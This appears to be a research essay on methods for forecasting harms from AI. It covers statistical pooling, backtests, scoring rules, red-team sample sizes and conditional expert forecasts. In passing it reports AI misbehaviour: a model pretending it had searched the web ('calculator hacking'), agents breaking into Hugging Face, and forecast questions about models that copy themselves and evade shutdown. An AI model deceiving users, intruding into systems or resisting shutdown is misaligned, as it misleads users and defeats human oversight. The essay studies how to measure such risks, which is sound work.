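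The broad predictor in the inflation studies was past inflation rather than a distant cause of inflation, so its closest equivalent for AI is the past record of the harm being forecast. The euro-area results are therefore a reason to include past harm in any forecast for a year ahead, but they provide little evidence about general capability scores.

### Partial pooling

Partial pooling can supply some of the missing weights. The forecaster starts with a trend shared by similar harms, then adjusts the estimate for each harm using its own data, giving more weight to more precise data.

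Let a harm's slope be the number of times its rate per use doubles when the general capability index rises by 10 points. Then

pooled slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × shared slope

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the standard error of the harm's own slope, and τ is the standard deviation of the true slopes across the group. If the records are very precise, s is small and w is close to 1. If the harms in the group respond to capability in nearly the same way, τ is small and w is close to 0.

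In this invented example, the shared slope is 0.5 and τ is 0.4. Banks record payment fraud case by case, but there are only a few known cases of criminals using AI to extort money from hospitals.

| | Payment fraud | Extortion of hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Own slope | −0.1 | 1.5 |
| Standard error | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Weight on the harm's own data | 94% | 20% |
| Pooled slope | −0.06 | 0.7 |
| Forecast from the shared trend alone | +41% | +41% |
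| Forecast from the harm's own data alone | −7% | +183% |
| Pooled forecast | −4% | +62% |

The forecasts give the change in the harm rate when the index rises by 10 points. The general trend hardly affects the fraud forecast, because the records are good enough to show that fraud isn't following it. The few extortion cases suggest that the extortion rate will almost triple, but the pooled forecast treats most of that rise as noise. Its 95% interval is still wide, from no change to a 164% increase.

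The forecast for extortion depends heavily on τ. The pooled forecast would be +43% if τ were 0.1 and +116% if τ were 1. A forecaster with only a few harms in the group can't estimate τ precisely, so they should report the forecast for several values of τ. The well-recorded harms help rule out some values. For example, if τ were 0.1, a fraud slope as far from 0.5 as −0.1 would be extremely unlikely.

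The standard error also covers only random noise. Suppose banks changed their definition of fraud during the period, and the forecaster thinks this could have shifted the slope by about 0.5 in either direction. Including this uncertainty cuts the weight on the fraud data to 38% and changes the forecast from a 4% fall to a 21% rise.

Forecasting further ahead has a similar effect if the link between a harm and capability drifts over time. With a typical drift of 0.2 a year, the weight on the fraud data falls from 94% to 48% for a forecast four years ahead. This assumes the shared trend is steadier than the individual ones, which is plausible if criminals switch methods as defences improve.

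The harms in the group need to be similar enough that we can learn about one from another. Payment fraud and extortion might qualify, since the same criminals can use the same models for both. Robotaxi crashes don't belong with them, because the index doesn't measure driving software.

### Predicting uplift from benchmarks

The regression that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for predicting uplift has the form

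U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

where U is the uplift ratio and each BM is a model's score on one benchmark. For biology, they suggest a test of how reliably a model follows instructions along with graduate-level biology exams. For cyber, they suggest general coding tests along with tests of exploit-writing. Developers could then estimate the uplift from a minor new version using its scores alone. They would run human trials as occasional checks, or when the predicted uplift crossed a threshold.

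There is hardly any data to fit such a regression to. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of human uplift, but only five report ratios, nine in total and all for biological tasks. The one cybersecurity trial on the list had 62 volunteers but reported no ratio.

The ratios also vary between trials of the same model. No choice of benchmarks could explain this, because a model's benchmark scores don't depend on the trial. On plans for acquiring a biological weapon, the trial in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's system card gave a ratio of 2.1, but a later trial of the same kind gave 1.5 for that model. A third trial, on reconstructing a virus, gave 1.32.

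Using only ratios from the same trial avoids the problem but leaves at most three models. A regression with an intercept and two benchmarks can fit three results perfectly even if the benchmarks are unrelated to biology. The highest ratio on the list is 2.5, while Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest uplift that should cause concern, so the regression would have to extrapolate well beyond its data. It also can't use the infinite ratios that arise when people without AI score zero. Predicting the success rate with AI, given the rate without it, would avoid infinite ratios.

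Even a good fit would predict performance only on the safe tasks that researchers use in place of dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a safe task should predict performance on similar tasks with an R² above 0.25, but an R² of 0.25 reduces the typical error by only about 13%. In their appendix, they set a much weaker standard, a correlation of 0.25, which is an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the error by 3%.

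Partial pooling would make the proposal more practical. Each domain could start from a shared relationship between uplift and the general score, and the domain's own benchmarks would gain weight as trials accumulated. Developers should also randomly choose some of the models for human trials. If they test only models with high predicted uplift, they won't find the dangerous ones that the regression misses.

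### Counting the same tests twice

General and specific indicators often share tests. Epoch AI's cyber index, for example, includes the tests in its general index. If both indexes rise, the two rises partly reflect the same test results.

Suppose two indicators each average 40 equally noisy tests and share 32 of them. The correlation between the errors in the two averages is then 32/40, or 0.8. If each indicator gives a forecast with a standard error of 0.4, a forecaster who treats the errors as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.28 for the average of the two forecasts. The correct figure is 0.38, so the forecast interval should be about a third wider.

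Double counting can also make the forecast too high. In a hypothetical example, a rise in general capability might imply 40% more intrusions, and a rise in exploit-writing skill might imply 30% more. Multiplying the two increases (1.4 × 1.3) gives 82% more. But if exploit-writing improved only because general capability rose, the 40% already includes its effect.

A regression fitted to past harm automatically accounts for the overlap between the indicators, though its weights will be unstable if there are few data. A forecaster combining the indicators by hand can use the general score and the difference between the specific indicator and the value the general score predicts for it. If the general score predicts a 10-point rise in cyber skill and the actual rise is 13 points, only the extra 3 points are new information. The forecaster can also remove the shared tests from one of the indicators,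 as Pimpale and colleagues did when they excluded the benchmark they were predicting from their general score.

The gap is noisier than either indicator, because it contains the errors of both. For two indicators with the same variance and independent errors, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability − correlation between them) / (1 − correlation between them)

If a general capability score and a specific indicator each have a reliability of 0.9 and their correlation is 0.8, the reliability of the difference between them is only 0.5. Half of the variation in that difference is then noise, so an unusually large difference is likely to shrink when researchers repeat the tests. Until they do, a forecaster should count only about half of it.

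### Indicators that become targets

An indicator can lose its value once developers start training for it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that intrusions have doubled with every 10-point rise in scores on an exploit-writing test. A developer then trains a model on problems much like those in the test, and its score rises by 10 points. If the model's skill against real software improved only as much as a 2-point rise would usually reflect, intrusions should rise by about 15%, but a forecast based on the score would have them double.

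Training aimed at a safety test, such as Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, can cause the opposite error and make the forecast too low.

Training for a test doesn't always make the score misleading. A model that practises on a wide variety of real software flaws may become as dangerous as its score suggests. The indicator fails when training improves the score and the underlying skill by different amounts, and the score alone isn't enough to tell whether that has happened.

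A general score gives some protection against inflated results, because averaging dilutes the effect of any one test. If a developer inflates one test score by 20 points, an average of 40 tests rises by half a point, while an average of 4 rises by 5 points. But developers also compete on general scores, and averaging doesn't help if they train for most of the tests in an index at once.

A better safeguard is to keep some tests private and compare them with the public ones. If a model's public scores rise by 10 points and its private scores by 2, the forecaster should rely mainly on the private scores. Private tests need replacing too, since developers may learn what they contain or accidentally train on similar tasks.

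## Comparing the forecasts on past data

A backtest on past harm could show which kind of forecast works better, but nobody seems to have published one that compares how well a general capability score and specific indicators predict a real rate of harm from AI. Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest on benchmark scores, and Vaccaro and colleagues have proposed a regression for uplift but have not fitted it to data.

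In the closest published work, OpenAI researchers compared several methods for predicting how often a new model would misbehave in ordinary use. None of the methods used a general capability score.

### Predicting misbehaviour in ChatGPT

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next response. An AI grader then checked the responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about using a tool. They used the share of bad responses as the forecast and tested it by running the same grader on roughly 700,000 responses from the weeks after GPT-5.4's release.

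They compared this simulation with two simpler methods. The first assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave at the same rate as GPT-5.2. The second used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts tests, which consist of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. It converted the test results into real-world rates with a curve fitted to three earlier models. The tests cover only nine of the categories, all of them kinds of disallowed content.

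The simulation was more accurate than the converted test results in 6 of the 9 categories. It was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but scored slightly worse on average across all 20. Its largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation's software and the real product.

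They emphasise that the simulation won in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This is less impressive than it sounds, because nobody knows in advance which categories will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in those 11.

They also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale. Much of this correlation comes from stable differences between categories, since sexual content is always far more common than extremism. Their published rates for GPT-5.4 in the nine categories of disallowed content give a correlation of 0.92 for the simulation's predictions, compared with 0.88 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

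The same published rates are enough for a rough version of the missing comparison, assuming general capability rose with each release from GPT-5 through GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. A forecaster with only a general score could predict that every kind of misbehaviour will get worse as capability rises or, more carefully, that each kind will keep rising or falling as it has since GPT-5. The table shows how often each method predicts the direction of change correctly.

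| Method | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything gets worse as capability rises | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 9 of 18 |
| Each category continues in its past direction | 3 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 12 of 18 |
| Challenging Prompts tests | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 12 of 18 |
| Simulation | 6 of 9 | 7 of 9 | 13 of 18 |

Predicting that every category would get worse did no better than chance. The other three methods performed too similarly to rank, especially since the categories tend to move together. Six of the nine rates fell with GPT-5.2 and six rose with GPT-5.4, so the 18 results contain much less information than 18 independent ones. The table also can't separate the effect of general capability from the effect of time, because capability rose with every release.

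### Setting up a fair test

A better test would start by fixing the outcome, including its source and denominator, and the methods to compare. It needs at least these five:

| Method | Forecast for the next period |
|---|---|
| No change | The latest harm rate |
| Time trend | A curve fitted to past harm rates by date |
| General | A curve relating past harm rates to a general capability score |
| Specific | A curve relating past harm rates to the chosen indicators |
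| Combined | A curve that uses both |

With quarterly data from 2023 to 2026, the forecaster could predict each quarter from the ninth onwards using only data from earlier quarters. This gives eight forecasts per method.

Each forecast may use only what someone could have known when it was made. This is hard to arrange because counts change as late reports arrive, and versions of the same record can differ. The hackathon team's data had 215 incidents for 2024, while Williams and Scurrell cite a total of 233. A backtest has to use one version of the records and, for each forecast, only what that version contained on the forecast date. Abraham and colleagues correct their counts for late reports, and a backtest can do the same if it estimates the delays from reports that had arrived by that date.

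Capability scores change too, because new test results can alter Epoch AI's estimate for an old model. A forecaster at the time also couldn't have known how capable the next year's best model would be. Using that model's actual score in the backtest shows whether capability and harm are linked, while using a predicted score shows how well the whole forecast would have worked. Reporting both results is useful because a general score might be strongly linked to harm and still be hard to predict.

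Hindsight is hardest to keep out of the choice of indicators. Anyone who picks indicators in late 2026 knows that deepfakes came to dominate the incident records and that AI agents broke into Hugging Face. The forecaster may also try many combinations and keep the one that fits best. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026) describes the same problem in financial trading, where the best of 200 tested strategies may have a good record by luck alone.

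Publishing the forecasts before the outcomes exist avoids this. Williams and colleagues registered theirs publicly, though they improved the simulation after GPT-5.4's release and filed new predictions on 20 April 2026. No one on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day.

One accurate forecast is weak evidence that a forecasting method is reliable. For example, FIRST, an association of security response teams, reported an error of 7.48% for its 2025 forecast of how many software vulnerabilities would be published. For 2026 it gave a median of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to SecureWorld's *FIRST Forecast* (2026). The count passed 100,000 by mid-November. At the year's average pace it will end above 114,000, barely inside the interval and almost twice the median.

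The error was visible by April, when publications to date were 46.3% above a lower FIRST projection of 43,757 for the year (Gamblin, 2026, *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*). Gamblin attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations, not to software suddenly becoming less secure. A backtest that ended in 2025 would have made FIRST's method look very reliable, so the test period should include at least one abrupt change if the records contain one.

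### Scoring the forecasts

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they really believe. Some familiar measures are not proper. Percentage error, which FIRST uses, rewards forecasters for predicting less than they expect. If 50 and 150 incidents are equally likely, the average percentage error is 33% for a forecast of 50 and 67% for a forecast of 100. Checking only whether the outcome falls inside the interval rewards forecasters for giving very wide intervals, such as zero to a million.

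The logarithmic score is proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened, so lower is better. For a count y and a forecast of λ incidents, if the count follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for independent events),

score = λ − y ln λ

after dropping a term that is the same for every forecast. Suppose one method predicts 100 incidents, another predicts 120, and 115 happen:

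100 − 115 × ln 100 = −429.6

120 − 115 × ln 120 = −430.6

The forecast of 120 scores better by about 0.97, which means the actual count was about 2.6 times (e^0.97) as likely under that forecast as under the other. The forecaster adds up these differences over all periods in the backtest.

Williams and colleagues used a version of the logarithmic score for proportions. With K bad responses among N and a predicted rate of p, the score is

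−(K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)) / N

A forecast that is wrong by a given factor loses more points when events are common. Predicting twice the true number loses about 6 points if there were 20 events and about 307 if there were 1,000 (before dividing by N). A few common kinds of misbehaviour can therefore largely determine the average score.

This seems to have happened in the OpenAI study. The team had registered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 responses, when the correct figure was 267.7. The simulation's average score was better than the no-change forecast's with the wrong figure and slightly worse with the correct one. Neither difference was statistically significant. A forecaster who cares most about rare but serious harms should decide in advance how much weight each harm gets, or score each one separately.

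### Series that rise together

A backtest can mislead mainly because almost everything to do with AI has grown at once. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring AI agents, states that business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300% in 2025 and that the length of tasks agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months. Its lead author works for an AI underwriting company. Press interest has also grown, and Atherton told Time that this accounts for part of the rise in incidents.

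The logarithms of the AI Incident Database's totals for 2023 to 2025 (149, 233 and 362) lie almost exactly on a straight line, with an R² above 0.999. Any other series that rises steadily will fit them about as well, whether it is a general capability score or something unrelated to AI.

Including a time trend among the methods helps show whether a capability score predicts harm any better than the date alone. But while progress is steady, the score and the date give nearly the same forecasts, and more data from such periods can't show which predicts better. The most informative periods are those when the pace of progress changed, as it did in 2024.

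Forecasters can also compare changes instead of levels. In this invented example, both series rise every year.

| Year | Capability score | Change | Incidents | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | | 50 | |
| 2 | 110 | +10 | 58 | +8 |
| 3 | 118 | +8 | 70 | +12 |
| 4 | 130 | +12 | 78 | +8 |
| 5 | 137 | +7 | 90 | +12 |
| 6 | 150 | +13 | 97 | +7 |

Capability scores and incident counts have a correlation of 0.99, but their yearly changes have a correlation of −0.94. Incidents rose least in the years when capability rose most, so the score would not help predict which years will be bad. It could still help predict harm over the long run. For instance, if criminals take a year to adopt a new model, a jump in capability raises incidents the following year, and the forecaster should compare each change in harm with the previous year's change in capability.

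### Comparing firms, models and harms

Another remedy is to compare groups that went through the same period but had different exposure to AI. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 large US firms to which Anthropic gave early access to Claude Mythos Preview for finding flaws in software. Chinese and Russian technology firms couldn't get it. The estimated effect is

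(change in firms with access) − (change in firms without access)

Anything that affected both groups equally cancels out, such as growing press interest or a worldwide rise in hacking.

Firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, relative to the other firms, but the number that attackers exploited did not change. The share of these firms' vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. Someone who used disclosed vulnerabilities as an indicator of attacks would have expected attacks through these firms' software to more than double.

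The comparison has limitations. Anthropic chose the firms, and Chinese firms work under different disclosure rules. Mosk observed when firms released fixes but not when users installed them. VulnCheck's figures imply that the total number of exploited flaws roughly doubled in 2026, so the result for these firms may not hold elsewhere.

Still, other records support the same conclusion. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) examined a decade of public data on more than 300,000 vulnerabilities and found that the time from disclosure to attack had not noticeably changed, despite the surge in disclosures in 2026.

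Forecasters can also compare models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the OpenAI simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. For each category of misbehaviour, they ranked five OpenAI models by simulated rate and by actual rate. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.57 across 18 categories. Because they ranked models within each category, the stable differences between categories could not inflate this figure. The predictions were much worse for misbehaviour in agents' work, which WildChat hardly covers.

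Sheahan and Carroll also had an AI judge look for misbehaviour of any kind in responses from 15 models. Eleven of those models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that tests for serious misconduct in artificial scenarios, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.97. They suggest that both may be measuring a general quality of safety. If so, a forecaster could include a general safety score in a backtest alongside the general capability score. But both measures show similar trends over time, so release dates may explain part of the agreement.

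Finally, the forecaster can apply every method to a harm that AI should hardly affect but that enters the records in the same way. For computer intrusions, this could be data breaches from stolen laptops, if the same agency collects reports of both. If a general capability score predicts these breaches as well as it predicts intrusions, its link to intrusions probably comes from reporting or a shared trend. The forecaster has to choose the harm carefully, because AI could affect it indirectly, for example by making online crime so easy that thieves stop stealing laptops.

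### How much small counts can tell

Even a well-designed backtest may have too few incidents to show which method forecasts better. In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, so the standard deviation around a forecast of 100 is 10, and the earlier forecasts of 100 and 120 are two standard deviations apart.

Real incidents tend to come in clusters, since one leaked exploit can lead to dozens of intrusions. Clustering makes the variance larger than the mean. If the variance is four times the mean, the standard deviation is 20 and the forecasts are only one standard deviation apart. The table shows the effect on a backtest where the correct average is 120 every year.

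| | Variance equal to the mean | Variance four times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between the forecasts | 2 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation |
| Chance that the forecast of 100 scores better in a given year | 17% | 32% |
| Years until the forecast of 120 is 95% likely to be ahead | 3 | 12 |

Forecasts of rarer harms take much longer to tell apart. Separating a forecast of 5 from one of 6, also a 20% difference, would take about 60 years even without clusters. *Modeling Sparse and Bursty Vulnerability Sightings* (2026) tries to forecast counts of this kind, namely how often individual software flaws will appear in exploits, scanning tools and discussions.

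Clusters also affect how to judge a single miss. The hackathon model's median forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, but 362 occurred. Under Poisson variation, the forecast was 3.5 standard deviations too low, which would be strong evidence against the model. With four times the variance, it was 1.7 standard deviations too low, which could be chance. A forecaster should estimate the variance from earlier data and use a distribution that allows for it, such as the negative binomial, for both forecasting and scoring.

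Splitting years into months gives more data points but no more incidents, and a cluster of incidents can span several months. Adding countries or industries helps more if their incidents are reasonably independent. The OpenAI researchers largely avoided the shortage of incidents because they could grade so many conversations. In 700,000 responses, even a misbehaviour that occurs 5 times in 100,000 should appear about 35 times.

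### Correcting for noise in past changes

Companies that test changes to their products have a similar problem with noise but far more data. Schultzberg shows how they can learn from past changes whether a gain on a test predicts a gain for users. Each change is one data point, with an estimated effect on the test and an estimated effect on the outcome. Noise in the two estimates makes the relationship between them look weaker than it is:

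observed R² = reliability of the test effects × reliability of the outcome effects × true R²

In his main example, the true effects on the test have a variance of 4 and the noise adds 1, so the reliability is 4/5, or 0.8. The true effects on the outcome have a variance of 0.09 and the noise adds another 0.09, so the reliability is 0.5. A true R² of 0.6 then appears as 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24.

To undo this, the analyst subtracts the known noise from each variance. The covariance needs no correction if the two kinds of noise are independent. In the example the squared covariance is 0.216, so

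before correction: 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24

after correction: 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.60

The correction can't make up for data that contain too little information. Schultzberg simulated collections of 200 past changes. With a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected estimate was too low by 0.37 on average, and the corrected one was too high by 0.03. But with a true R² of 0.2 and twice as much noise as signal, the corrected estimate had a larger typical error than the uncorrected one (0.24 against 0.17).

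He warns that the correction exaggerates the link if the errors in the test and the outcome are related. In his simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors turned a true R² of 0.6 into an estimate of 0.86. This could happen to a forecaster who measures both the indicator and the harm from the same incident reports.

Selection can distort the estimate even more. If the data include only changes that had already passed an informal check, the estimate can reach 1 when the true value is 0.6. Records of harm from AI have much the same bias, because they cover only models that developers judged safe enough to release.

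### Headlines on Upworthy

Schultzberg tried the method on real experiments from Upworthy, a website that showed different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers and counted the clicks. After he removed unsuitable tests, 183 headline changes remained. An AI model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and he compared the change in that rating with the change in clicks.

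He measured both quite precisely, with reliabilities of 0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks. Even after correction, the ratings explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks (R² = 0.023). The rating would have had to rise by 134 points on a scale from 0 to 100 for him to be 90% sure that a new headline would get more clicks. Under this method, every headline therefore needed a real experiment.

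The AI judged how informative a headline was, but people often click on headlines because they leave something out, so this result doesn't show that tests in general fail to predict outcomes. The same mismatch could easily occur with harm, though. A test might measure very precisely how well a model explains an attack, while the number of attacks depends on how many criminals ask for an explanation.

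### Random audits

In Schultzberg's main example, a company launches a change without an experiment if it gains more than 2.9 points on the test, drops it if it loses more than 3.0, and experiments on everything in between. He proves that the results of those experiments are compatible with any failure rate, from zero to 100%, among the changes launched without one.

His remedy is to run experiments on a random share of the changes that the company would otherwise launch on the test result alone. In the example, these changes should improve the outcome by 0.38 percentage points on average, and a lower figure suggests the link has weakened. In his simulation of a broken link, running experiments on 40% of these changes cut the number of harmful launches after the break from 59 to 23, because the company typically noticed the problem within three or four periods and went back to experiments.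 A lower share also works, but more slowly.

The company has to randomly choose which changes to audit. If it checks only the launches that already look suspicious, it learns little about the rest.

### Product experiments and harm from AI

Schultzberg's reasoning applies to any surrogate, but the data on most harms from AI are much poorer than the data from a website. In a product experiment, a randomly chosen group of users gets the change and the others don't, so the difference between the groups is due to the change. When a developer releases a model, everyone may get it at once, while attackers, defences and the amount of use are also changing. A forecaster can estimate how much harm changed after the release, but can't estimate the model's contribution well without a comparison like Mosk's.

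There are also far fewer releases than product changes, and the outcome is much noisier. If the estimated effects of releases on a rare harm have a reliability of 0.1, a true R² of 0.6 would appear as 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.6, or about 0.05, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 20 or 30 releases.

Successive AI models also differ more than successive headlines do, which makes the problem of pooling unlike cases worse. Criminals also adapt to safeguards that worked before, while headline readers have no reason to adapt.

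Misbehaviour in ordinary chat is the harm whose measurement can most resemble a product experiment. A developer can release a model to a random group of users first and grade a random sample of all their conversations, including those that no automatic filter flagged. The OpenAI researchers' check after release was close to an audit because they sampled conversations at random. They could add a general capability score to the methods they compare, although each release would add only one new score.

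In computer intrusions, a developer sees only the part of an attack that goes through its own service, and usually doesn't learn whether the attack did any damage. It could closely investigate a random sample of accounts and ask the apparent victims what happened. That would provide a small but unbiased sample for studying the link between misuse of its own models and harm. The sample wouldn't cover open-weight models that criminals run on their own computers.

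## Testing forecasts of harms that are too rare to count

Backtests and random audits only work for harms that happen often enough to count. There are no known AI-enabled biological attacks, so nobody can yet score a forecast of how often such attacks will happen. Forecasters can still use the lack of known attacks to rule out some rates, and they can test some of the forecast's assumptions.

### What zero events can rule out

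If a harm has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound on the harm rate at 95% confidence:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For example, if a developer tests 520 prompts and finds no harmful response, the bound is 0.57%. At that rate, a service that receives a million similar prompts a day would produce about 5,700 harmful responses a day.

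The same rule works for years. Four years without an AI-enabled biological attack rule out only rates above 0.75 a year. Bringing the bound below 1% a year would take about 300 years, and AI would have changed so much by then that the early years would be of little use in estimating the current rate. The rate is still very uncertain after a single event. If something has happened once in 50 years, the 95% interval for its rate runs from about once in 2,000 years to once in 9 years.

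### Clean results from red-team tests

In red-team tests, people or programs try to make a model misbehave. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that how much we can learn from a test that finds no misbehavior depends mostly on how common the harm is. The table applies her method to a benchmark of 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench. The last column compares each harm rate with a rate half as high.

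| True harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts show no harm | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% | How much likelier a clean result is at half the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 14 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 1.3 times |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 1.03 times |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 1.003 times |

If a benchmark of 520 prompts produces no harmful responses, that is strong evidence that the harm rate is below 1%. Even one harmful response would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate should produce about five. But a clean result is almost worthless for testing whether a developer has halved a rate of around 1 in 10,000, because the benchmark would usually produce no harmful responses either way. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which is too few even for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

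Comparing two models takes more data than checking one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. A forecaster who wants to know whether a rare kind of misbehaviour is becoming more common will therefore often learn nothing from two consecutive tests that find no cases of it.

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent, but many benchmarks contain variations on a few templates. With ten variations per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, 520 prompts give about as much information as 274 independent ones. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular benchmarks resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled real users' messages. Her sample of messages came from ordinary use,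 so the benchmarks might still resemble what attackers write.

A skilled red team can provide much stronger evidence than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team's method succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts, none producing a harmful response, to provide equally strong evidence that a model's harm rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the red team's method also succeeds against 85% of safe models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Developers therefore need to test the method on models they already know to be safe or unsafe, and Kaur notes that they almost never report such results.

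### Estimating rare responses with fewer samples

Testers can get past the rule of three to some extent by making the rare event more common and then correcting for the change. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, draw responses from an altered version of a model that misbehaves more often. They then weight each harmful response by how likely the original model was to produce it:

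estimated harm rate = average of (harmful: 1 or 0) × (probability under the original model / probability under the altered model)

If 40% of the altered model's responses are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to produce each of them, the original model's harm rate is 0.4 / 4,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about this size from 500 samples, and their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing.

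They also showed that testing each request only once can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, gave a harmful response to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once. When they drew 10,000 responses to each request, it gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them.

A related method extrapolates from a small test to a large deployment. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each query's probability of producing a bad response. The highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested.

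Both methods measure what a model writes. To forecast a rare harm such as a biological attack, a forecaster would also need to know how often a dangerous response leads to an attack, and sampling more responses from the model cannot provide that.

### Conditional forecasts

When the harm itself is too rare to observe, forecasters can ask experts how their estimate would change if an indicator crossed a certain level. Let H be the harm and C the event that the indicator crosses the level. A consistent set of answers satisfies

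P(H) = P(C) × P(H | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(H | not C)

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees a 20% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She also sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28%. To be consistent, she would have to lower it to 15.7% if it didn't.

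A question is informative if its answer should change the estimate a lot and neither answer is nearly certain. Rosenberg and colleagues measure this as the expected improvement in a person's logarithmic score from learning the answer. By this measure, Alice's question is about 2% as informative for her as learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, which is similar to the best questions in their study.

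These answers don't show what Alice thinks would cause a catastrophe. She might raise her estimate after strict AI laws pass, because she thinks governments would pass them only if AI had become alarming.

### An adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Rosenberg and colleagues, for the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 11 people who were sceptical of existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all the concerned participants were experts in the field. For eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read, debated and looked for questions that could be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

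Both groups' forecasts changed little. The median sceptic's forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's from 25% to 20%. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, many participants didn't attribute their changes to the debate. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The pair of participants that Rosenberg and colleagues used as typical gave forecasts 22.7 percentage points apart. Learning the answer should, on average, narrow that gap to 21.5 points, a reduction of about 5%.

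The gap would remain large partly because the sceptics started so low. If METR found these abilities, the median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. The sceptics also gave this finding only a 1% chance. The median concerned participant gave it a 25% chance, but their forecast would be 25% if METR found the abilities and 23% if it did not.

Broad economic measures were poor indicators for 2030. The question of whether US economic growth would average at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030 had no value to the median person in either group. But the concerned group's most informative question was whether growth would become "transformative" by 2070. This suggests that a broad measure can matter to people's forecasts if it reaches an extreme level, though 2070 is too late to help anyone forecast the next few years.

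Each group's most informative question for 2030 was whether people who shared its views would change their minds. That may be sensible, since those people would presumably have seen new evidence, but a forecaster still wouldn't know which evidence to watch. With only 22 participants, the ranking of most questions was also too uncertain to rely on.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

The institute used conditional forecasts again in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The participants estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028.

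The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the VCT, the virology troubleshooting test, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also had to keep their models closed and protect them against jailbreaks, and companies that make DNA had to screen customers and orders.

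Most participants expected AI to match the top team on the VCT only after 2030. The institute then worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, to test the models available at the time. Its summary, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

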